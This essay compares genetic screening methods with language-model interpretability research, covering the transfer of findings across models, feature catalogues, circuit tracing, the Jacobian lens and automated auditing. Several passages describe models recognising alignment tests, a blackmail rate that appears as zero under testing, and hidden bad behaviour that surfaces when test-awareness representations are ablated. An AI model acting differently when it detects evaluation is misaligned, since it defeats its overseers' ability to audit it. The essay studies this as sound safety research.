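Interpretability researchers can only study the models that exist now, but they mostly want to make later ones safe. Component-first researchers expect mechanisms to carry over to later models. Gao, for example, thinks understanding is more likely than a quick fix to hold up in very different future systems. Behaviour-first researchers rely more on their methods carrying over, since they can make a new steering vector for a new model within hours.

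Geneticists faced a similar question when they studied yeast and flies. Their work proved useful in medicine because many genes are conserved, meaning that very different organisms inherited them from a common ancestor and still use them in similar ways.

### A human gene that rescued yeast

Paul Nurse applied Hartwell's approach to fission yeast in the 1970s. Nurse (2017) recalls in *A Journey in science* that few scientists then expected yeast to reveal much about division in other cells. He found that one gene, *cdc2*, controls two important steps in cell division. His group later found that DNA from budding yeast, Hartwell's species, could rescue a *cdc2* mutant. Hartwell had already studied the gene responsible.

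The two yeasts are only distantly related, so Nurse wondered whether people had the gene too. But he hesitated to spend his colleagues' time on an "obviously long-shot project", since yeast and people may have last shared an ancestor 1.5 billion years ago. Then Melanie Lee joined the laboratory and asked for a difficult project.

Lee first searched without success for human genes that resembled *cdc2*. She then put human DNA into yeast *cdc2* mutants, which cannot divide when warm, and found one that grew in the heat. She and Nurse spent weeks ruling out explanations such as contamination. Even if the human DNA had rescued the mutant, it might have carried a different gene that made up for the fault. The sequence settled the question, because more than 60% of the protein's amino acids were the same in both species and the two proteins differed in length by only one amino acid. Lee and Nurse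 (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, concluded that yeast and people probably share parts of the mechanism that controls cell division.

Nurse had also found *wee1*, a yeast gene whose mutants divide when they are too small. By 2017 researchers were testing a drug that blocks the human version in cancer patients.

### From fly embryos to human immunity

Mutations in some fly genes make one body part develop as another. A fly with a mutation in *Antennapedia*, for instance, can grow legs where its antennae should be. In June 1983 two researchers in Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel tested whether other animals had similar genes. They made a piece of *Antennapedia* radioactive and checked whether it would stick to DNA from worms, grasshoppers, mammals and other animals.

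It stuck to a few fragments in these very different species. McGinnis and Levine (2024), in *A blueprint most wonderful, the homeobox discovery*, recall colleagues immediately suggesting possible errors, such as contaminated samples. They repeated the experiment many times before they were confident. The shared sequence, now called the homeobox, codes for a part of a protein that binds to DNA. By the end of 1984, researchers had also isolated homeobox genes from frogs, mice and people.

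A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Gehring (2026) describes this and two of his other discoveries as "entirely unexpected at the time". But at least one person, the fly geneticist Ed Lewis, had predicted in a 1980 grant proposal that people would have such genes. He later told McGinnis that he had included the idea only to improve his chances of getting the money.

The fly gene *Toll* took longer to become important in medicine, and nobody studying fly embryos could have planned it. Nüsslein-Volhard and her colleagues knew it as a gene that mother flies need for their embryos to form a belly. In 1996 Jules Hoffmann's group found that adult flies also use it to fight fungal infections. The next year Ruslan Medzhitov and Charles Janeway reported a human version that switches on immune defences. In 1998 Bruce Beutler's group, which had started from a trait, some mice's failure to react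 to a bacterial toxin, traced it to mutations in the mouse version.

Geneticists chose yeast and flies largely because they were easy to breed and study. They learned only afterwards how much of what they found carried over to other organisms, and the famous examples are findings that did.

### When a gene carries over but its effects do not

Some genes work only partly in another organism. In *A Synthetic Human Kinase Can Control Cell Cycle Progression in Budding Yeast*, Davey, Andrighetti and colleagues (2011) replaced a two-part enzyme that yeast needs to copy its DNA with the human version. The yeast grew normally under standard conditions, but only if both parts were human, because neither human part could attach to the yeast version of the other. Even then, the yeast could not form spores and was unusually sensitive to long exposure to a drug that interferes with DNA copying.

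The result can also depend on the species that receives the gene. *CDK2*, a close human relative of *cdc2*, can replace the corresponding gene in budding yeast but not in fission yeast.

Mice are much closer to people, but results in mice can still be misleading. Mice that lack the cystic fibrosis gene often die of blocked intestines but do not develop the lung disease typical of human patients. The gene does a similar job in both species, but the effects of losing it depend on the rest of the body. Such differences help explain why about half of the knockouts in Wilson and colleagues' comparison shared no feature of the human disease.

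### What a claim about other models requires

Language models trained separately have no common ancestor. If they contain similar parts, it is because they learned similar tasks from similar text, much as birds and bats evolved wings independently. The success of yeast and fly genetics is therefore weak evidence that findings will carry over between models. The comparison with genetics works better for a model and its fine-tuned versions, which inherit its weights.

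Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers who find a circuit in one model should specify which other models they expect to have it. Architecture, initial weights and training data can all make a difference. They should also explain what would count as the same circuit. Trott suggests five ways in which parts of two models could correspond:

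- They do the same job.
- They develop at a similar point in training.
- They are in similar positions, such as the middle layers.
- They interact with other parts in similar ways.
- They correspond to similar geometric patterns in the weights or activations.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, but the others help researchers say exactly what they expect to find.

To test this, Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of small open models. The study covered four model sizes and nine training runs of each size, all starting from different random weights. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but the layer where they appeared varied much more. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, so they may not serve the same purpose in every model.

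*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found strong similarities in the large-scale structure of four training runs of a small model, along with some differences it could not explain.

### How many parts recur

Individual neurons match much less often. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small. For each neuron, they looked for the neuron in another copy whose activations were most closely correlated with it over 5 million tokens. With so many candidates, some would match fairly well by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

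excess correlation = best match in the other model − best match after scrambling that model's neurons

The scrambling replaces the neurons with random mixtures of one another. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 without scrambling and 0.2 with it, the excess is 0.6. Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and at the last stage they checked, only 5.7% qualified. The figure was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

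Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, even though only about one neuron in 18 is universal. This suggests that the predictions depend heavily on a small set of shared neurons. The effect is surprisingly strong for so few neurons, and researchers should check whether it also holds in larger models. The method for identifying universal neurons can miss a concept that one network stores in a single neuron and another spreads over several.

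Sparse autoencoders could help with that, but even on the same model, their features depend partly on the random numbers training starts from. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched between training runs in a dictionary of 512 features, but only about 54% in one of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found a 93% match for a dictionary of 15 features, and cites earlier work that found about 30% for large ones. So when two models' dictionaries differ, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

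### Similar concepts in different places

Two models may also represent the same things in different layers. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared how a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model process computer code. For each element of a programming language, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that used it in different ways and kept the neurons that were active in every prompt. Wilam then removed neurons that were also active when the same word appeared only in a comment or a variable name. The remaining neurons seemed to respond to the concept itself.

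Largely the same concepts had the highest share of such neurons in both models. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean an identical order. But this concept-specific activity peaked around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek. Two models are too few to show which difference in training or design caused this. If the pattern holds in other models, a list of concepts from one model would be a useful guide to another, but researchers would have to locate each concept again.

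Circuits also carry over only partly between models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for a simple kind of arithmetic were 52–82% similar in structure across three model families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found less agreement between models on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had used with GPT-2 small. In one model, the most important heads were the kind that attend to the previous token; in another, the kind that turn attention away from the repeated name; and in a third, the kind that copy the correct name.

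Xu's results need checking, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small gives the correct name the higher probability only 57% of the time on this task, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Unless the prompts differ in an important way, one of the two set-ups is probably faulty.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

Behaviour-first researchers can test transfer directly by taking a probe or steering vector from one model and using it in another. The two models' activations have different dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, first learned a linear translation between them from 12,800 ordinary texts unrelated to the concepts they wanted to transfer. They then translated the first model's vector into the second model's space to steer the second model, and translated the second model's activations into the first model's space to score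 them with the first model's probe.

They tried this with truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They measured each probe by the chance that it gives a random example of the concept a higher score than a random counterexample, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The share of performance that survives the move is

(score of transferred probe − 0.5) / (score of the model's own probe − 0.5)

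For example, if the model's own probe scores 0.97 and the transferred one 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. The actual transferred probes kept 81–91%. Steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The difference may be partly due to the translation, which was less accurate on texts about the concepts than on ordinary texts.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that steering vectors could be unreliable when transferred, even between two sizes of Gemma. Vectors meant to make the model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

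Researchers rarely need to transfer a vector to a new model, though, because they can compute a new one from that model if they still have the contrasting prompts. Some lessons about method also seem to carry over. In all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between averages that Chen and colleagues used for persona vectors. This supports the behaviour-first expectation that methods last longer than particular findings.

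But prompts can become outdated too, as Anthropic's alignment tests did once Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise them.

### Catalogues for models that soon disappear

A geneticist can spend a career on one species. Turco and colleagues could combine two decades of screens of the yeast deletion collection because each strain still lacked the same gene. AI researchers move between models much faster. Little more than a year passed between Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Lindsey's update, and by then the company's researchers had also studied Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.2.

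Olah and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2020, in a passage that Trott quotes. If all models shared the same features, researchers could make something like a periodic table of them. If models mostly did not share features, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

The value of a slow catalogue therefore depends on how much of it researchers can reuse. Suppose the first catalogue costs *C* and a share *f* of the work carries over to each later model. The total cost for *k* models is

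*C* + (*k* − 1)(1 − *f*)*C*

In the earlier example, the dictionary took 10,000 hours to build and saved that much time after 1,000 questions. If researchers have to start again for each of five models, they need 5,000 questions to make up for 50,000 hours of work. If 80% of the work carries over from the first model to the others, the total is 18,000 hours and they need only 1,800 questions. They also need to finish each dictionary before its model goes out of use, because time saved on later questions can't make up for finishing too late.

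*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reuse some of the work. The team trained one feature dictionary for four small models from different developers, and it captured almost as much of the variation in each model's activations as a separate dictionary would have. They then froze the dictionary, so the features kept their existing labels, and added new models by training only the parts that translate each model's activations into the shared features and back.

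When Ognev and colleagues gave each shared feature a single label, only about 17% of the features they evaluated had a label that was clear in at least one model. The features' effects on outputs were also only partly similar across models, with correlations of around 0.5. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the ablation and steering tests on each new model.

### What automation changes

If researchers could rebuild a catalogue in a day, it would matter much less that the catalogue went out of date in six months. Some of the work is already that fast. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of software tools, took between 86 and 366 seconds to search for a circuit in models from six families, without adjustments for each family. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers had already chosen the tasks. Such a search identifies which parts of a model matter for a task, but people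 or AI agents still have to work out what those parts do.

Automation reduces the work that behaviour-first methods take too, so it doesn't by itself favour cataloguing components. Its main effect is that less work is lost when findings don't last. Trott argues that researchers would need to know which findings generalise even with very fast tools, because explaining why models are similar or different is part of understanding them. Researchers would also need a theory of those similarities and differences to make sense of results from a great many models.

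Developers have a more practical reason to want general findings. They must decide how to train a model before it exists, when even the fastest tool can't examine it. They can only use what they have learned from earlier models.

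## How the two approaches joined in genetics, and whether they are joining in interpretability

Geneticists can now start from a trait and from thousands of known genes in the same experiment. Forward and reverse genetics merged gradually, as researchers gained a complete list of genes, a cheap way to disable any of them, and measurements detailed enough to show how losing each one affects a cell.

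Sequencing gave researchers a list of genes, for yeast in 1996 and for people a few years later. RNA interference then let them silence thousands of chosen genes, and from 2013 CRISPR let them disable genes in human cells more completely. Detailed measurements for nearly every active gene in a human cell followed in 2022.

### A cholesterol gene found from both ends

The two approaches joined in the discovery of the gene *PCSK9*, before anyone had CRISPR. Some families inherit dangerously high levels of LDL cholesterol, which builds up in the arteries. Geneticists had traced many cases to two genes, and in 1999 a French team linked others to a region of chromosome 1.

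The team first searched slightly the wrong region, as Abifadel, Varret and colleagues (2003) explain in *Mutations in PCSK9 cause autosomal dominant hypercholesterolemia*. One man in the original family had high cholesterol but did not share the same stretch of chromosome as his affected relatives. His other blood fats later showed that he did not fit the diagnosis. A second large family gave a LOD score of 4.26, or odds of about 18,000 to 1 in favour of linkage, and the corrected region contained 41 genes.

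Nabil Seidah's laboratory in Montreal reached the same gene from the other direction, by studying a family of enzymes that cut other proteins. It found the ninth member by searching for DNA that resembled the eighth's. In *The PCSK9 discovery, an inactive protease with varied functions in hypercholesterolemia*, Seidah (2021) recalls that the new gene was very active in the liver and lay close to the region the French team was studying. The gene was one of 41 candidates, and its activity in the liver made it the obvious one to check. The French team sequenced it in its patients and found two mutations that raised cholesterol, which showed that the gene had a role in disease.

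Researchers still had to find out whether the mutations made the protein more or less active. In 2004 a team gave mice extra PCSK9, and the animals lost many of their LDL receptors, which remove LDL from the blood. In 2005 researchers found that people with one disabled copy of the gene had about 40% less LDL cholesterol. The same year, a team reported that mice without the gene had about three times the usual number of LDL receptors in their livers. A 2006 study linked disabled copies to a lower risk of heart disease, and in 2006 and 2007 researchers described apparently healthy people with no working PCSK9.

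Drug companies therefore had good reason to think that blocking the protein would be useful and safe. Doctors have prescribed antibodies against it since 2015. These lower LDL cholesterol by about 60%, and cardiovascular risk by 15% in people already taking statins, according to *The discovery of PCSK9 as a pivotal point*. The drugs arrived 12 years after the gene's discovery, whereas Eder and colleagues found that a first-in-class drug typically took 22 years from the first publication behind it. In this case, each approach removed a delay that the other would have faced alone, though one famous success can't show that combining them is usually faster.

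The gene's family also misled researchers. PCSK9's relatives cut other proteins, so Seidah's group ran many experiments to find out what PCSK9 cuts. It cuts only itself, then attaches to the LDL receptor and takes the receptor to the part of the cell that destroys proteins. A feature's resemblance to other features could likewise help interpretability researchers find it but lead them to the wrong mechanism.

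### Disabling thousands of genes in one dish

In January 2014 two teams published a method that made this kind of meeting routine. Shalem, Sanjana and colleagues, in *Genome-Scale CRISPR-Cas9 Knockout Screening in Human Cells*, wanted to know which genes make melanoma cells vulnerable to vemurafenib, a cancer drug. They used a pooled screen, in which cells with different disabled genes grow together:

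1. They designed 64,751 guides, short RNA sequences that each direct the cutting enzyme Cas9 to one gene. The guides covered 18,080 genes, with three or four for each.
2. They put the guides into viruses that insert themselves into a cell's DNA, and infected the cells with few enough viruses that most infected cells received only one.
3. They added an antibiotic that kills uninfected cells. In the others, Cas9 cut the target gene, and the cell usually disabled it by repairing the cut badly.
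4. They treated some of the cells with vemurafenib for 14 days and left others untreated.
5. They sequenced the guides in both groups and counted them. If a guide had become much more common in the treated cells, losing its target gene had probably made them resistant.

The amount of virus matters because a cell with two guides has two disabled genes, and nobody can tell which one made it resistant. Shalem and colleagues used about 0.3 viruses per cell. By the Poisson formula, the share of infected cells with exactly one is

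0.3 × e⁻⁰·³ / (1 − e⁻⁰·³) ≈ 86%

In a CRISPR screen, researchers disable known genes, as in reverse genetics, and find which ones affect a chosen trait, as in forward genetics. They know which gene each guide RNA targets, so they avoid the mapping that took ten years for Huntington's disease.

The top results included two genes that earlier work had linked to vemurafenib resistance, along with four new ones. Using several guides for each gene guarded against chance results. A guide with no real effect has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. The chance that four such guides all do so is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, so it probably wouldn't happen to even one of the 18,080 genes. For the ten highest-ranking genes, an average of 78% of the guides were in the top 5%, compared with only 20% in an earlier screen that used RNA interference.

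RNA interference did worse partly because it leaves some of the protein behind. When Shalem and colleagues tested the gene *NF2* separately, all five guides made cells resistant, but only the most effective of the RNA interference molecules did. A small amount of the protein was apparently enough to keep cells vulnerable. A steering vector that only partly suppresses a concept could fail to change a model's behaviour for a similar reason.

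The other team first tested its method on a question whose answer it mostly knew. In *Genetic Screens in Human Cells Using the CRISPR-Cas9 System* (2014), Tim Wang and colleagues used about 73,000 guides to target 7,114 genes. They treated cells with a chemical that kills them unless one of their DNA repair systems is broken. Four genes encode that system, and each of the 20 most abundant guides in the surviving cells targeted one of the four. With this evidence that the method worked, they tested a chemotherapy drug, etoposide. They found the gene for the drug's known target protein and *CDK6*, whose role was previously unknown.

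### Reading what each lost gene does

A pooled screen needs a trait that sorts the cells, such as survival, which limits what researchers can discover. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* that genes can affect growth through quite different mechanisms, which then have to be separated in further experiments. Researchers also have to pick the trait in advance, so they can miss effects they didn't think to look for. Reverse geneticists could measure many effects at once, but usually for only a few genes.

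Perturb-seq removes much of this trade-off. Researchers disable or repress genes in a pool of cells, as before, but then identify which guide each cell received and measure how much messenger RNA it was making from thousands of genes. Replogle and colleagues used a version of CRISPR that represses genes without cutting them. They targeted 9,866 genes in a leukaemia cell line, ran smaller screens of essential genes in the same line and in retinal cells, and analysed more than 2.5 million cells.

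A larger screen is more useful than its cost suggests. The cost rises in proportion to the number of genes, *n*, but the number of pairs that researchers can compare is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

A screen of 100 genes allows 4,950 comparisons. A screen of 9,866 genes costs about 100 times as much but allows nearly 49 million comparisons, almost 10,000 times as many.

These comparisons helped Replogle and colleagues work out what unfamiliar genes do. They chose ten poorly understood genes whose loss had much the same effect as losing genes that help build ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. For nine of the ten, repressing the gene caused clear defects in ribosome production. Losing another unfamiliar gene, *C7orf26*, had effects similar to losing any of three members of a large, well-studied protein complex. Further experiments showed that its protein physically joins those three.

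Measuring gene activity also revealed effects that a growth screen would have missed. Repressing any one of 771 genes clearly changed the activity of other genes but had a negligible effect on growth. Even so, only 31% of the targeted genes produced a detectable change in gene activity when repressed, compared with 1.9% of the control guides. The true share is probably higher, because some guides did not repress their targets well. But there may also be many genes that a leukaemia cell does not need when growing in a dish, as with yeast in a rich medium.

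The relationships between genes also depended on the type of cell. They were similar when the team measured the leukaemia cells on different days (a correlation of 0.82), but much less so between leukaemia and retinal cells (0.37). A detailed map of one cell type may therefore be unreliable for another.

### Which of these advantages interpretability has

Interpretability researchers can disable parts of a model even more easily than geneticists can disable genes. But in a pooled screen the drug sorts the cells, because only resistant ones multiply, whereas a person or another model has to score every answer a language model gives.

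Measuring what happens inside a model is also easier than inside a cell. Perturb-seq captures only the messenger RNA in each cell, whereas researchers can record every activation in a model at every step. Measuring behaviour is harder, because a model, unlike a melanoma cell, may act differently when it recognises a test.

Suppose researchers had screened Claude Sonnet 4.5 by ablating one component at a time and counting how often it blackmailed someone. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests was 0%, so ablating a component that helps to produce blackmail would not have changed the rate. Ablating one that detects tests might have raised it. The researchers could then have mistaken the test-detecting component for one that restrains bad behaviour. They would have needed to deal with evaluation awareness before they could trust the rest of the screen.

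The largest gap in interpretability is the list of parts, because researchers still disagree about whether to list neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Early lists of genes also had errors, and geneticists did not know what many of the genes did, but they agreed on what kind of thing to list.

Researchers may not have to agree on the best units for explaining a model before they run a screen. Giaever and colleagues deleted thousands of yeast genes without knowing their functions, and researchers could likewise ablate every neuron in a model. But ablating neurons one at a time may show very little if a concept is spread over many of them. In that case, a screen of features could find a cause that a screen of neurons missed.

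### From one prompt to the features behind the answer

Anthropic's circuit tracing, introduced in 2025, joins the two approaches on a small scale. Researchers choose a prompt and find which features led to the model's answer. To do this, they replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders, which approximate the layers' computation using a few active features.

For instance, they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that linked "Dallas" to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these in the original model with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They chose the prompt to study a behaviour, took the features from a catalogue that wasn't built for this question, and used the intervention to test the connection between the behaviour and the features.

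A pooled screen is broader than circuit tracing, because it tests nearly every gene for an effect on the trait. Circuit tracing explains one answer to one prompt, and the model might use other features to answer a similar question. Researchers would therefore have to trace many examples of deception before they could say much about deception in general. Each trace also depends on how closely the transcoders match the layers they replace.

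### Listing what a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens starts from a much more general behaviour, the ability to put something into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the lens to find concepts that a model could report, whether or not it does.

A small change to an activation in a middle layer affects the activations in the final layer, which determine the model's next word. A table of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average the effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

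*J* = average of (change in final activation / small change in middle activation)

They read an activation *h* by multiplying it by *J*, then applying the model's own procedure for turning final activations into word scores to the result. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose changing one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 0.9 on one prompt out of ten and has no effect on the others, for an average of 0.09. Another direction that raises the score by 0.4 on all ten prompts averages 0.4, so it counts for more in the lens. But a direction that raises the score by 0.9 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.9 on the other half averages zero, so the lens would miss it even though it changes the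 score on every prompt.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion more formally. It shows that the lens favours "coherent features", roughly directions along which a small change grows strongly and consistently. Like inspecting the cuticle in the fly screen, using the lens will tend to reveal certain things and miss the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed these representations to test what they do. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. The researchers compare the representations to a global workspace, a shared store that some neuroscientists think makes information available for conscious thought. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and Ostrow and colleagues are neutral on whether the features that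 the lens finds have to form a workspace. The lens can be useful for auditing even if the comparison with the brain is wrong.

In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. Ablating these representations could bring out bad behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. This agrees with the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, but using the lens did not require anyone to choose evaluation awareness as a target first. Seidah and the French team similarly reached *PCSK9* from different directions. The agreement makes the finding more credible, though it needs the same check on ordinary tasks as the earlier vector.

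In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

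### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also join the two approaches by comparing two versions of a model. The training that produced the difference is like a mutation whose origin they know. They can look for changes in both behaviour and parts, then test whether the changes in the parts cause the changes in behaviour. OpenAI's team did this when it traced bad behaviour in a fine-tuned GPT-4o to the "toxic persona" feature, and Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons. Crosscoders describe the activations of two models with one shared set of features, which shows researchers which features both models use.

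Gurnee and colleagues compared a model trained only to predict text with a version trained further to act as an assistant. In the assistant, the lens showed signs of empathy or concern about safety while the model was still processing the user's message. When the researchers started the assistant's answer with words that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". The further training had apparently changed how the model processes a request as well as how it answers.

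They also made a change of their own and followed it from training to behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained this directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and ablating these representations removed most of the improvement.

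This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers predicted that the training would work and then largely reversed its effect by removing what it had added. But they designed the change themselves, and such a change is easier to trace than the many that ordinary training makes.

### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents could carry out many more of these experiments than people can. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes an agent that would take an expert's complaint about an answer, form a hypothesis about its internal cause, locate the features or neurons responsible, try several ways of changing them and check for side effects. The agent would start from behaviour and choose from a full set of component-level tools. This is still a research agenda, though agents already do parts of the work. They have been more successful at describing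 neurons than at finding the causes of natural behaviour.

Barez wants to judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong. This is a better standard than whether the explanation sounds convincing, but experts can make mistakes too, as one of his own examples shows. In it, a model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The system reports that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive. Barez mistakenly treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis, and suggests steering the model's features to improve its answers to similar questions.

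However, jet lag does not cause breathlessness, which after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. The report about the features could be accurate and still lead a doctor to make the model more dangerous. This is especially worrying because Barez wants experts' corrections to change the model permanently. An agent would have to check a correction against cases with known diagnoses, as well as confirm that the model had changed as the doctor asked.

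### Training an assistant to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt, of the research organisation Transluce, proposed a third strategy in December 2025. He thinks researchers who work from practical tasks pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones. He also thinks complete reverse engineering is indirect and may be impossible. He would instead train specialised AI assistants to understand other models.

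An assistant must be trained on a task that it can do well only by learning something important about a model's insides. For example, it might have to predict the result of an intervention, or identify which neurons to ablate to turn a behaviour off. With enough data, the assistant could become better than any person at understanding that model. Researchers would also need to design it so that people could find out what it had learned.

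Predictive Concept Decoders are an early version. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts what the model will do from that list alone. Barez reports that the system learned from about 100 million tokens of web text and uses 16 concepts at a time. Its developers then trained it further to answer people's questions. Anyone who doubts an answer can look at the concepts it came from.

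Steinhardt's proposal changes the purpose of a catalogue of components. He values a short list of concepts because people can inspect it, whether or not it matches the model's true units. If he is right, researchers could make progress without settling whether those units are neurons or features. They could also measure success by whether their predictions about interventions are correct, rather than by anyone's opinion of a label.

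But an assistant's answers need checking too. Barez objects that a system trained to predict accurately may give explanations that sound correct without helping anyone catch a mistake. He also thinks a flat list of concepts leaves out how they combine, which is a weakness in a method meant to account for such combinations. Steinhardt accepts part of this. He suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas, and rewarding assistants for making testable claims or helping people do better at a task.

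Those rewards would work best for the kinds of claims people already know how to test. An assistant trained on ordinary text might never encounter the activations of a model that is hiding its aims, and could give confident but wrong answers about them. Developers could include models with planted faults in the assistant's training, but planted faults seem to be easier to find than natural ones.

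Geneticists faced a milder version of this problem with large screens, and confirmed a sample of the results one at a time. Replogle and colleagues tested ten predictions about ribosomes, and nine were right. If a developer tested ten randomly chosen answers from an assistant and nine were correct, the assistant's true accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 88–92%. Testing 1,000 predictions might take an afternoon in a language model but would be a large project in human cells.
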